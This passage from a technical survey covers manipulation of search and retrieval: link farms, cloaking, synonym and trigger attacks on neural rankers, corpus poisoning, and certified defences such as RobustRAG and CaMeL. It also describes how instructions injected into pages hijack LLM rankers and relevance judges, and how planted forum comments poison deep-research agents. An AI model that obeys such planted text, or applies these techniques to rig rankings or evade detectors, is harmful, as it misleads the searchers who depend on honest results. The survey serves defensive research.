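The proof relies on overlap between the lists. Suppose the most common label wins 90% of the random copies, and swapping a word for a synonym changes a fifth of the list that its random replacements come from. After two such swaps, at least 0.8² = 64% of the random draws are unaffected, so the label's share can fall by at most 36 points, to 54%, and it still wins. After three swaps the unaffected share is 51%, the label could drop to 41%, and the proof fails. If all the words in a group of synonyms had the same list, a swap within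 the group would change nothing, and the proof would cover any number of such swaps. This is close to synonym encoding and has the same drawback, that random replacements destroy more meaning as the lists get broader.

Both proofs cover only the substitutions on the list. If "prize" may become "award" or "reward", the certificate does not apply to "prizze", to a Cyrillic letter inside the word or to a paragraph of office talk added at the end. A spammer can therefore still get past a filter certified only against synonyms by adding innocent words. A provider can extend the list, but each addition increases the number of sentences the proof must cover and usually lowers the accuracy it can certify.

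### Certificates for rankings

A search engine needs a different guarantee, because a ranker has no single correct label to protect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, call a ranked list certified top-*K* robust if no permitted attack can move a document from below position *K* into the top *K*. Their method, CertDR, averages a ranker's scores over copies of a document with random word substitutions and bounds how far any set of synonym swaps can change that average.

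Suppose the page in tenth place has an average score of 0.80 and the boot seller's page has 0.55. If the permitted swaps can raise the seller's average by at most 0.20, the seller's page can't score above 0.75, and the top ten is safe from this attack. A page at 0.65 would get no guarantee, because the limit would allow it to reach 0.85, even if nobody found swaps that lifted it into the top ten. Wu and colleagues report that CertDR clearly outperformed defences without proofs on two web-search datasets. The certificate doesn't cover a seller who adds a paragraph, publishes a new page or buys links.

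### Voting among retrieved pages

Some certificates for retrieval-augmented generation hold whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of bad pages stays within a limit. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The language model answers the question separately for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage, and the system then combines the answers. An attacker who plants a passage can control the answer based on it but can't influence how the model reads the others.

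For a multiple-choice question, the system counts one vote per passage. If ten passages split 7 to 3, an attacker who replaces one of the seven can narrow the vote to 6 to 4, which doesn't change the answer. Replacing two can produce a 5–5 tie, so the answer is certified against one bad passage but not against two.

Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops those with low counts. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. With ten answers and the default settings, a keyword needs a count of at least two. A single planted passage can add only one to any count, so a name that appears in no other answer is dropped.

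To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords from the uncorrupted passages into those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that can't survive, and those the attacker could push either way. They run the model on every possible combination of keywords from the third group and take the worst answer. If that group has more than about 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to test, and they record no robustness for that question. Another version of the defence combines the model's next-token probabilities from each passage, which suits longer answers.

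The tests used ten passages from Google Search per question, one of them under the attacker's control. On 100 short-answer questions about recent news, the keyword version with the model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly in ordinary use, compared with 69% without the defence. Under one existing prompt-injection attack, accuracy was 72% with the defence and 5% without it. The certified accuracy was 38%, which is the guaranteed minimum against any attacker who controls a single passage, even one who knows everything about the defence.

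The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as much computing time as an undefended system. It reduced quality more for long answers than for short ones, and scores for generated biographies fell by up to about 15 points out of 100. Processing each page in isolation also makes it hard to answer a question that requires facts from two pages.

The certificate depends on useful honest passages outnumbering planted ones, and it drops to zero once the attacker controls five of the ten. Xiang and colleagues consider one or two bad pages realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results. That is plausible for a popular question, but if an obscure product has only three relevant pages, one seller might own two of them. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that several honest sites have copied from one another. Later work has similar limits. The default test in *PRA-RAG*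 (2026), a provable method that combines small random groups of passages, corrupts one passage out of eight (20%, rounded down).

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also uses the order of the search results. It checks which retrieved documents contradict each other and looks for the largest set that agrees, giving preference to higher-ranked documents. This can break a tie when ten pages split 5 to 5. The preference helps when the ranker is hard to manipulate, but it gives an advantage to an attacker who has already reached first place. Xiang and colleagues ignored rank for that reason.

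### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Another approach limits what can happen if planted text misleads a language model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL that separates planning from reading.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the total of their latest order to their accountant. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the order email, extract the total, look up the accountant's address and send the message. A second model reads the email and returns the total, but it has no tools and can't add steps to the program. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords, nothing acts on them. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every action. If the recipient's address had come from the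 email instead of the user's contacts, the code could block the message or ask the user to approve it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The detector PIGuard caused a much larger drop on the same benchmark, although the two experiments used different set-ups. CaMeL works poorly on tasks whose steps depend on the untrusted text, such as "do whatever this email asks". Someone also has to write the rules, and users who see too many approval requests may start to accept them without reading.

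These rules restrict what a system does but don't ensure that the text it reads is true. In the example, the email could still contain a false total, and the accountant would receive it. The problem is larger in search, which usually produces an answer rather than an action. If the boot seller's page describes a leaky boot as waterproof, the second model can extract the claim correctly, the program can follow every rule, and the searcher will still get a false answer.

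## Keyword and link spam in web search

Search engines faced attackers who adapted to their defences long before researchers began to attack image classifiers. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* defines web spamming as actions meant to mislead a search engine into ranking pages higher than they deserve. This definition depends on intent, which a search engine can only infer from a page's words, its links and how it responds to visitors.

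### Repeating words

A ranker that simply counts how often a page contains the words of the query is easy to fool. A page that says "boots" 100 times would score ten times as high as one that says it 10 times. BM25, a standard formula for matching queries to pages, limits this by giving each repetition less credit than the one before:

contribution of a word = *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁)

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears and *k*₁ is a setting, often 1.2. With *k*₁ at 1.2 and page length ignored, one occurrence contributes 1.0, 10 contribute 1.96 and 100 contribute 2.17. The contribution never exceeds 2.2, however often the word is repeated. The full formula gives rare words more weight and counts each occurrence for less on a longer page, so padding a page also reduces the contribution of the words already there.

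Spammers can respond by adding many different words, since the first occurrence of each new word still earns full credit. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) describes pages stuffed with dozens or hundreds of popular but irrelevant words to match more queries. Some contained run-together words such as "freemp3" to catch searchers who leave out the space. Others had the extra words in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

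### Farming links

A site owner controls every word on a page but not, at first sight, the links that other sites give it. PageRank, the algorithm that made Google's name, uses those links to score pages. It imagines someone who follows a random link from the current page with probability *c*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is:

*r*(*p*) = *c* · Σ *r*(*q*)/out(*q*) + (1 − *c*)/*N*

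The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, out(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/*N*.

Suppose a spammer sets up 1,000 pages that link only to one target, and the target links back to all of them. Let *t* be the target's score and *b* the score of each supporting page:

*b* = 0.85*t*/1,000 + 0.15/*N*

*t* = 0.85 × 1,000*b* + 0.15/*N* = 0.7225*t* + 127.65/*N*

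*t* = 127.65/(0.2775*N*) = 460/*N*

The target scores about 3,070 times as much as a page with no incoming links, even though nobody outside the farm links to it. Without the links back, it would score only 127.65/*N*. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. The farm's 1,001 pages have a combined score of 1,001/*N*, an average of 1/*N* each, but the links concentrate almost half of the total on the target.

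Spammers can raise their targets' PageRank further by cooperating. If two spammers with farms of this size link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the supporting pages, each target gets a PageRank of 851/*N* under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula. Spammers mainly need domain names, hosting and time to do this.

### Spreading trust from vetted sites

TrustRank makes link farms less useful by changing where the imaginary visitor jumps. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) replaced the random jump to any page with a jump to one of a small set of sites that a person had checked. Trust then flows along links as PageRank does. A farm that no trusted site links to, directly or through other sites, scores zero however many pages it has.

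"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested its method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. To choose sites to check, the researchers ranked them by how many others could be reached by following their links. Many of the top sites were spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The researchers therefore kept only sites listed in major directories, examined 1,250 and chose 178 as the trusted set.

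The three researchers then sorted all the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, with the highest scores in the first group, and checked a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second group were spam. When they formed groups of the same sizes using TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. One of the researchers had judged which sites were spam, which may have biased the results. TrustRank gives a score of zero to honest sites that nobody links to, and more than a third of all the sites had no incoming links.

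Spammers can respond by getting a link from a trusted site. Each of the 178 sites has a score of at least 0.15/178. If one of them links to 20 others, each receives at least 0.85 × 0.15/(178 × 20), which is about 1,110/*N* when *N* is 31 million. A single link can therefore raise a page's score more than twice as much under TrustRank as the whole 1,000-page farm did under PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose trusted sites run by identifiable institutions, such as governments and universities, which probably makes them harder to buy. But trust also passes to sites further along the chain of links, including message boards where anyone can post a link. Spammers could also set up a "honey pot", a useful page, such as a copy of software documentation, that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam.

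A spammer can also take over a site that already has a good reputation. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) looked at archived copies of spam sites that ranked well for product searches and concluded that some owners had probably sold their sites or lost them to hijackers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the sites' old links explained their high ranks.

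### Showing the crawler a different page

In cloaking, a server sends one page to the search engine's crawler and another to human visitors. The crawler might receive a detailed guide to hiking boots while visitors see an online casino. Word and link analysis can't reveal this if the engine has only the crawler's copy.

To detect cloaking, a search engine can fetch a page once as a crawler and again while posing as an ordinary browser, then compare the copies. The spammer can respond by recognising the engine's internet addresses. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* describes a patented method that avoids this problem by having a browser toolbar send the engine a signature of the page its user saw. The method may still be unreliable for pages that change quickly or are generated for each visit, because their copies differ even without cloaking. Collecting several copies from both crawlers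 and browsers would help, because a cloaked page differs consistently between the two, whereas news headlines vary between any two visits.

### Classifying the content

Ntoulas and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise spam pages by their content. They took a random sample of 17,168 English pages that Microsoft's MSN Search crawler had collected in 2004, checked each one by hand and labelled 13.8% as spam. The crawler filtered out some spam, so the share on the web as a whole was probably higher.

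Several simple measurements of a web page were related to spam. Pages with at least 24 words in the title were more likely to be spam than not. Repetitive text compresses well, and 70% of pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam. Compressibility was the best single measurement, but it identified only 27.9% of the spam.

A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about such measurements, did much better. It caught 82.1% of the spam, and 84.2% of the pages it flagged were spam. The researchers then combined ten trees, each trained with more weight on the pages that earlier ones had misclassified. The combined classifier caught 86.2% of the spam, and 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam. It wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, a false-positive rate of 1.3%.

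Ntoulas and colleagues tested each tree on pages it hadn't trained on, but the evaluation was static because spammers had written those pages before the classifier existed. The researchers did anticipate some evasion. They measured the share of a page's words that are among the 200 most common in English, which is unusually low when a spammer picks words at random from a dictionary. A spammer could raise this share by repeating "the", so the researchers also counted how many different common words appeared. To catch more careful mixtures of common and rare words, they checked whether short sequences of words were plausible.

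Copied or fluent machine-written text would pass that last check. Edits aimed at learned rankers can also get past older detectors. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), a word-spam detector set to pass 99% of normal passages caught only about 1% to 4% of the passages altered to fool a neural ranker.

### Publishers who copy the winner

Many site owners who edit their pages to rank higher aren't spammers. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) argue that site owners' incentives have consequences well beyond the need to fight spam. Researchers study these incentives as a game between publishers. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such games, describes the usual set-up. Each publisher starts with a given document and tries to rank highly for a query. In every round, the publishers edit their documents, see the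 new ranking and can read the competing documents.

The publishers don't know the ranking formula, but they can see which document ranked first, and that document is good evidence of what the ranker prefers. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) analysed this situation mathematically and ran competitions in which students wrote short texts. The analysis favoured imitating the winning document, and the students tended to do so. The boot seller could imitate the top page for "hiking boots" by covering the same points in similar words.

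Students competing over short plain texts may behave differently from businesses. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) therefore examined how highly ranked pages from a real web collection changed over time, and found that some of the changes resembled those the students made. This is only indirect support, because there was no concrete evidence that the pages' owners were trying to rank for the study's queries.

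Competing for several queries at once is harder, because an edit that helps with one query can hurt with another. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proved that such a competition doesn't always have an equilibrium, a state in which no publisher can gain by changing a document while the others stay the same, so publishers may keep revising indefinitely. In its competitions, people still copied earlier winners, but found it much harder to rank highly for multiple queries when a neural model ranked the documents. However, *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found neural rankers less robust than older models in most of its tests.

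Imitation can also leave searchers with less choice, even if every page is honest. Suppose that 60% of people who search for "boots" want hiking boots and 40% want fashion boots, and that ten shops could each write a page about either. An engine that orders pages by their probability of relevance puts every hiking page above every fashion page. Each shop wants to rank first, so all ten write about hiking boots, and 40% of searchers find nothing useful. The engine orders the available pages correctly, but its ranking rule influences which pages the shops write.

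Ranking pages by probability of relevance is a long-standing principle of search. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved that this can be suboptimal once publishers respond to the ranking. They also showed that adding some randomness can sometimes serve searchers better overall. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies another option, rewarding variety as well as relevance. In the example, a fashion page could then take second place ahead of eight similar hiking pages, which gives one shop a reason to write it.

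### How much spam reached searchers

To find out how much spam gets past these defences, Bevendorff and colleagues collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a service that passes on searches without identifying the user. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses BM25 to search ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of popular pages.

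The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn the site's owner a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. Honest review sites use them too, so the researchers also classified the sites that appeared most often by hand.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 4 (9%) |
| Bing | 42% | 14 (23%) |
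| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 19 (31%) |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 1 (3%) |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | Not classified |

Across thousands of pages, those ranked higher had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. These averages don't show that affiliate links raise a page's rank.

Spammers design their pages for Google and Bing and have no reason to target a research engine, though they would study ChatNoir too if millions of people used it. ChatNoir's low figures therefore don't show that BM25 resists spam better than a modern ranker. Testing ChatNoir on those pages is like testing a classifier on attacks made for another model.

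Google's results improved somewhat over the year. Its ranking updates often removed spam sites, but pages with affiliate links gradually recovered between updates. On Bing, the number of links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023 for the pages with the most affiliate links, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against them or benefited from Google's updates. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that neither the search engines nor the spammers had gained a lasting advantage. They also found that text became more repetitive on all the engines, which they took as a sign of falling quality. The study covers one kind of search in 2022 and 2023, so it can't show how much spam reaches searchers today.

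### Attackers who write the whole page

Links and keywords have the same weakness that Ilyas and colleagues later described in image classifiers, which rely on features that predict the right answer but become unreliable under attack. Links were a useful sign of quality partly because people made them for reasons unrelated to search rankings. Once search engines counted links, spammers had an incentive to manufacture them. Cloaking also resembles the invisible-character attacks on text classifiers, because in both the machine receives something different from what a person sees.

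Most research on evasion limits how far the attacker can change an input. An attack on an image can change each pixel only slightly, and TextFooler is supposed to preserve a review's meaning. A web spammer, however, can write 1,000 pages from scratch and link them together, so there may be no original version to compare a page with.

A successful attack is also harder to define. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a page's correct rank depends on the query and the competing pages. Two boot shops that link to each other may be helping their customers, manipulating the engine or both. Competition can even improve the results. Ben Basat and Kravi (2016), in *The Ranking Game*, point out that it encourages owners to improve their pages as well as to stuff them with keywords. An engine that penalised every edit made to gain rank would also punish the boot seller for adding accurate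 sizes and clearer photographs.

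## Attacks on neural rankers and retrievers

BM25 credits a page only for the query words it contains. A neural model learns from examples which texts belong together, so it can also connect "hiking boots" with "trail footwear". This helps searchers whose words differ from the site owner's, but it also gives the site owner new ways to raise a page's score.

Search engines can use neural models at two stages, first to retrieve candidate pages and then to rank them. In dense retrieval, the engine computes a vector for every page in advance, so a new query needs only one run of the model and many quick vector comparisons. A cross-encoder processes the query and one page together and outputs a relevance score. It can pick up how words in the query relate to words on the page, but it has to run again for every page, so engines use it only to rank the retrieved candidates. An attack on the retriever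 changes which pages become candidates, and an attack on the ranker changes their order.

### A ranking attack, step by step

Suppose the boot seller wants to rank higher for "waterproof hiking boots" and can see only the order of the results. The seller first submits many related queries and saves the ranked results.

The seller then trains a surrogate ranker on pairs of these pages. If the engine put page *a* above page *b*, a common loss for the pair is:

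loss = log(1 + exp(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*)))

Here *s* is the surrogate's score. If the surrogate scores *a* at 1.0 and *b* at 1.5, the pair is in the wrong order and the loss is 0.97. If training changes the scores to 2.0 and 1.0, the loss falls to 0.31.

Next, the seller tests edits on the surrogate. The seller's page might start with a score of 2.1, while the page in tenth place has 3.0. If a new sentence raises the score to 3.4, the seller publishes it, waits for the crawler to return and checks the page's real rank. If the page hasn't moved, the surrogate's prediction for that sentence was wrong, and the seller can add the new results to the training data and try again.

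*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks using a surrogate model become less effective the more the surrogate differs from the target in design or training data. Some newer methods skip the surrogate and test each edit on the target itself, which requires far more access to it.

### Four kinds of edit

PRADA (2022) replaces important words with synonyms, much as TextFooler does. PAT (2022) adds a short trigger phrase to the start of the page. IDEM (2023) has a language model write up to 500 sentences that connect the query to the page, and inserts the one that best combines a high rank with fluent text.

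Bigdeli and colleagues trained a larger language model to write such sentences, in a method they call CRAFT. To collect training examples, they gave a model the top five results for a query and had it write sentences for a low-ranked passage. A sentence could not contain or answer the query, but it had to use at least five related terms. They inserted each sentence at several points in the passage and ranked each version. If no version reached the top ten, the model revised its best attempts for up to five rounds. They then trained a second model on the most successful sentences and trained it further to prefer sentences that reached the top ten over the best ones that didn't.

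The tests used MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million short passages. For each of 200 queries, BM25 selected 1,000 candidates and a cross-encoder ranked them. The attacks tried to promote five passages ranked between 51 and 100, and the five ranked last. A separate language model measured perplexity, and a classifier scored each text from 0 to 1 for how acceptable its English was.

| Method | Reached top 10 from ranks 51–100 | Average places gained from there | Reached top 10 from ranks 996–1,000 | Perplexity | Acceptability |
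|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | – | – | – | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA (synonyms) | 1.2% | 13.4 | 0.0% | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| PAT (trigger phrase) | 1.4% | −3.3 | 0.1% | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM (connecting sentence) | 32.1% | 49.3 | 8.3% | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| CRAFT (tuned language model) | 44.5% | 59.7 | 22.2% | 42.5 | 0.8 |

Whole sentences were more effective and harder to notice than swapped words or triggers. PAT's phrases even lowered the average rank of passages that started between 51 and 100. In one example, CRAFT moved a passage about employee expense forms from 72nd to 4th place for a query about filling out an income tax return, while IDEM moved it only to 60th.

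The comparison favours CRAFT, because Bigdeli and colleagues trained it with feedback from the same cross-encoder they attacked. It also worked on rankers it hadn't trained on, though unevenly. It moved 43.1% of the passages from the easier group into the top ten on each of two other cross-encoders, 27.6% on a model that compares vectors and 19.0% on RankZephyr, which is built on a large language model. EMPRA, an older sentence-writing method, nearly matched CRAFT on the original cross-encoder, at 43.5%, but its text was less natural. CRAFT's advantage was larger for the passages at the bottom, where EMPRA reached only 10.7%.

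Bigdeli and colleagues also say that CRAFT needs no access to the target once it is trained. However, in their procedure the attacker inserts several sentences at different positions, ranks every version with the target and keeps the best. A site owner could do that quickly with a ranker on their own computer, but on a live engine they would have to wait for the crawler to fetch each version.

### One passage for many queries

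The attacks above promote a page for one query at a time. In corpus poisoning, an attacker can plant a passage that a dense retriever returns for many queries. Suppose two queries have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A legitimate page at (1, 0) scores 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second, while a planted passage at (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.99 with both.

The attacker can find this point by averaging the queries, because the passage's average score depends only on their average vector:

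(1/*N*) Σ *q*ᵢ · *d* = *q̄* · *d*

Here *d* is the passage's vector and *q̄* is the average of the *N* query vectors, which is (0.7, 0.7) in the example. Lengthening that average to 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). The attack works only for queries that are close together. A third query at (−0.6, 0.8) would score just 0.14 with the planted passage, so the attacker sorts the queries into clusters and builds one passage for each cluster. An honest page can still outrank the planted passage if it matches a query very closely. For example, a page at (0.8, 0.6) scores 1.0 with the first query.

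The attacker then needs text whose vector lies near the chosen point. As in HotFlip, gradients show which tokens to replace to move the passage's vector toward that point. Zhong and colleagues used this approach in 2023. Bigdeli and colleagues report that a small number of the resulting passages misled dense retrievers, even on subjects the passages weren't built for. They also describe a faster version based on cluster averages, whose passages transferred poorly from one retriever to another. Attacks of this kind often produce meaningless text, which can spoil a set of results but won't sell a product.

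### Hiding a page without knowing the query

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants to hide a page rather than promote it, and who doesn't know the queries, the retriever or the other documents. The attacker can only add a few words to the page, as a Wikipedia editor or forum commenter could.

The attack starts by having a language model write queries that the page might answer. It then alternates between two steps on a surrogate retriever. The first changes ten added tokens to reduce the page's similarity to the closest query. The second changes the queries to make them more similar to the page again. Together the steps look for:

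min over *d*′ of [ max over *q* of sim(*d*′, *q*) ]

Here *d*′ is the altered page and sim is the similarity between its vector and the query's. As in adversarial training, the inner step searches for the worst case, in this case the query most likely to retrieve the page. If even that query is far from the page, the real query should be too.

Li and colleagues altered every relevant document for about 400 queries on four subjects and measured recall, here the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 50 results. Recall fell from 44.2% to 37.5% on Qwen1.5-7B, a larger relative of the surrogate, and by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points on six other retrievers. The attack takes only about 23 seconds per document, but most of the relevant documents that appeared in the top 50 before the attack still appeared there afterwards.

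Even a good ranker can't recover a document that the retriever missed. Li and colleagues' method is much less useful for promoting documents. When they reversed it to promote one document for unrelated queries, the document's recall rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

### Instructions to a language model that ranks

Developers increasingly use large language models as rankers. The model may compare two pages at a time, pick the best of a small set or put a whole list in order. The pages' text is part of the prompt, so a site owner can try prompt injection.

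In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of instruction injected into a passage. One told the model to name the altered passage as the most relevant, and the other redefined relevance in that passage's favour. When GPT-4.1-mini chose from four passages, it picked the altered one 97.5% of the time with the first kind and almost every time with the second.

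In a second test, language models ranked BM25's top 100 results after Yin and colleagues added instructions to every irrelevant passage. They measured the rankings with nDCG@10, which compares the top ten with an ideal order on a scale from 0 to 1. A relevant passage earns full credit in first place, 63% in second and 29% in tenth. The table shows the worst result from four attacks, which placed each of the two kinds of instruction at either the start or the end of the passages.

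| Ranker | Without attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 0.695 | 0.691 |

BM25's own order scored 0.506, so all these models except Flan-T5 did worse than leaving the candidates in that order. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably in part because they follow instructions better, though the pattern was irregular in the Qwen family. The attacks hardly affected the smallest Gemma model, but it scored only 0.233 even without an attack.

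Yin and colleagues think Flan-T5 resisted attack because of its design, in which an encoder processes the whole text in both directions before the model writes anything. But they tested no other model family with this design, so differences in training could also explain the result. Flan-T5 also couldn't produce a valid answer when asked to rank a whole list.

The second test exaggerates the threat from a single site owner. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker is unlikely to know which candidates are irrelevant or be able to edit them all. The first test is closer to the boot seller's situation because only one passage changes, but that passage had to outrank three others rather than a hundred.

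RankZephyr resisted CRAFT's sentences better than the cross-encoders did, but this is weak evidence that language models make safer rankers, because CRAFT had learned from a cross-encoder and its sentences contained no instructions. Replacing a search engine's cross-encoder with a language model might make the engine harder to mislead with related terms but much more vulnerable to instructions.

### Relevance judges and BM25

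Developers also use language models as relevance judges, which grade search results in place of people. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that two simple edits fool retrievers, rankers and judges. One adds arbitrary sentences to a relevant passage, and the other inserts the query's words into an irrelevant one. Judges often gave perfect scores to relevant passages with unrelated additions, and even toxic additions generally didn't make the attacks less successful.

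A perfect score is sometimes correct. If the boot seller adds an advertisement to a good guide to lacing boots, the guide still answers a question about lacing. The score is a problem if the developer also takes it as evidence that the page is safe to show. A developer who tests a new ranker only with a language-model judge may also miss an attack that works on both the ranker and the judge.

BM25 has a different weakness from the language model, and an instruction such as "rank this page first" adds nothing to a page's BM25 score for "hiking boots", because it contains neither word. An engine can therefore limit the instruction's effect by combining the two rankers. Suppose it averages each page's positions in the two rankings, and the instruction moves a seller's page from 60th to 1st in the language model's ranking. The page is still 60th in BM25's, so its average is 30.5. A page without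 the instruction that ranks 6th and 10th averages 8 and stays ahead.

Combining rankers doesn't help against edits that raise both scores, such as inserting query words. IDEM's sentences may also raise both scores. Chen and colleagues found that a word-spam detector worked best on IDEM, and took this as a sign that the method adds query words. Combining rankers also makes ordinary search results less accurate if BM25 is the less accurate ranker, as it was in Yin and colleagues' test.

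### Detecting altered passages

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of passages altered by PRADA, PAT and IDEM, with about 144,000 examples for training. They trained classifiers to distinguish the altered passages from the originals. The table shows the accuracy of one based on RoBERTa. Half of the test passages were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attacks in the training data | Accuracy on PRADA | Accuracy on PAT | Accuracy on IDEM |
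|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA only | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PAT only | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM only | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The classifier was nearly perfect on attacks it was trained on and close to chance on the others. A check for acceptable English generalized better, with about 80% accuracy on PRADA and PAT and 59% on IDEM, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of normal passages. *Illusions of Relevance* found a similar weakness in classifiers trained to detect injected content, which performed inconsistently on unfamiliar topics and writing styles.

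Chen and colleagues also measured how the detectors affected search results. Each query had up to 1,000 candidate passages, at most three of them altered. They scored the results by averaging, across queries, 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage was in the top ten. The attacks lowered this score from 0.392 to 0.360. Removing the passages that the RoBERTa classifier flagged raised it to 0.385, but also removed about 12 unaltered passages per query. The acceptability check removed so many relevant passages that the score fell to 0.304, lower than with the attacks alone.

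Letting the classifier see the query as well as the passage raised its accuracy from 98.0% to 99.4% but lowered the search score to 0.356, below the score with no defence. Choosing a detector by accuracy alone would therefore have made the search results worse. The classifier had partly learned to treat relevance as a sign of an attack, because the altered passages had all been changed to look relevant to a query.

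None of these tests included an attacker who was trying to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues ran only a static evaluation. Bigdeli and colleagues found that CRAFT's text usually passed an acceptability check and a word-spam detector, but they didn't train a classifier on CRAFT's output or optimise CRAFT against one. Li and colleagues tested a perplexity filter in the same way. Their added tokens raised the perplexity of every document, but a threshold that removed the 100 documents with the highest perplexity from a collection of more than 50,000 would have caught only 3% to 11% of the altered ones. An attacker with a copy of a detector could add its score to the attack's loss function, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors.

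### How close the tests are to a commercial engine

CRAFT added about 20 tokens to each MS MARCO passage, and these passages average 56 words. The same addition would make up a far smaller part of a long web page. Yin and colleagues saw signs of this dilution in their tests, where instructions tended to work less well in longer documents.

The ranking tests also leave out much of what a search engine does. The rankers used only text, while commercial engines also consider other factors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only reranking and didn't rerun the first stage after altering a passage, so they don't know whether the altered passage would still have been a candidate. The tests also kept competing pages unchanged, although on the web their owners can copy a successful edit.

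A company that searches its own documents with a downloaded retriever or ranker has a setup much closer to the one in these experiments. It may have no links or user behaviour to consider alongside the text, and an attacker can practise on an identical copy of the model without querying the company's system.

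## Manipulating answers written by AI search

When a search system writes its own answer, a page's rank matters only insofar as it helps the page get into that answer. Suppose the boot seller posts a comment praising the shop's boots on a popular hiking forum. For the comment to lead to a sale, the system has to retrieve the page, use it as a source (usually shown by a citation) and recommend the boots. If 100 people ask about boots, the system might retrieve the forum page for 60 of them, cite it in 45 answers, name the boots in 30 and recommend them in 20. A researcher could truthfully report a success rate of 60%, 45%, 30% or 20%. The rate could also be reported as 50%, because the system named the boots in 30 of the 60 cases where it retrieved the page.

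Early research usually tested one of these hurdles and assumed that the attacker had already cleared the ones before it. According to *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation (GEO) and showed that adding citations, quotations or statistics to a page could raise its visibility in written answers by up to about 40%. Nestaas and colleagues then manipulated AI search products already in public use, including with text that pushed competitors down. PoisonedRAG, another early attack, planted a few false documents in a collection to make a RAG system give the attacker's chosen answer to particular questions. It assumes that the attacker can add documents to the collection, while most GEO research starts from a fixed set of already retrieved pages.

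### One comment, many questions

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that break a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but they often lead to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads.

The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch restaurants and cancelling a cable subscription, to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-written sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. To find the pages most useful to an attacker, Zhang and colleagues measured recurrence:

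recurrence of a page = questions on the topic that retrieve it / all questions on the topic

One YouTube page came up for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions.

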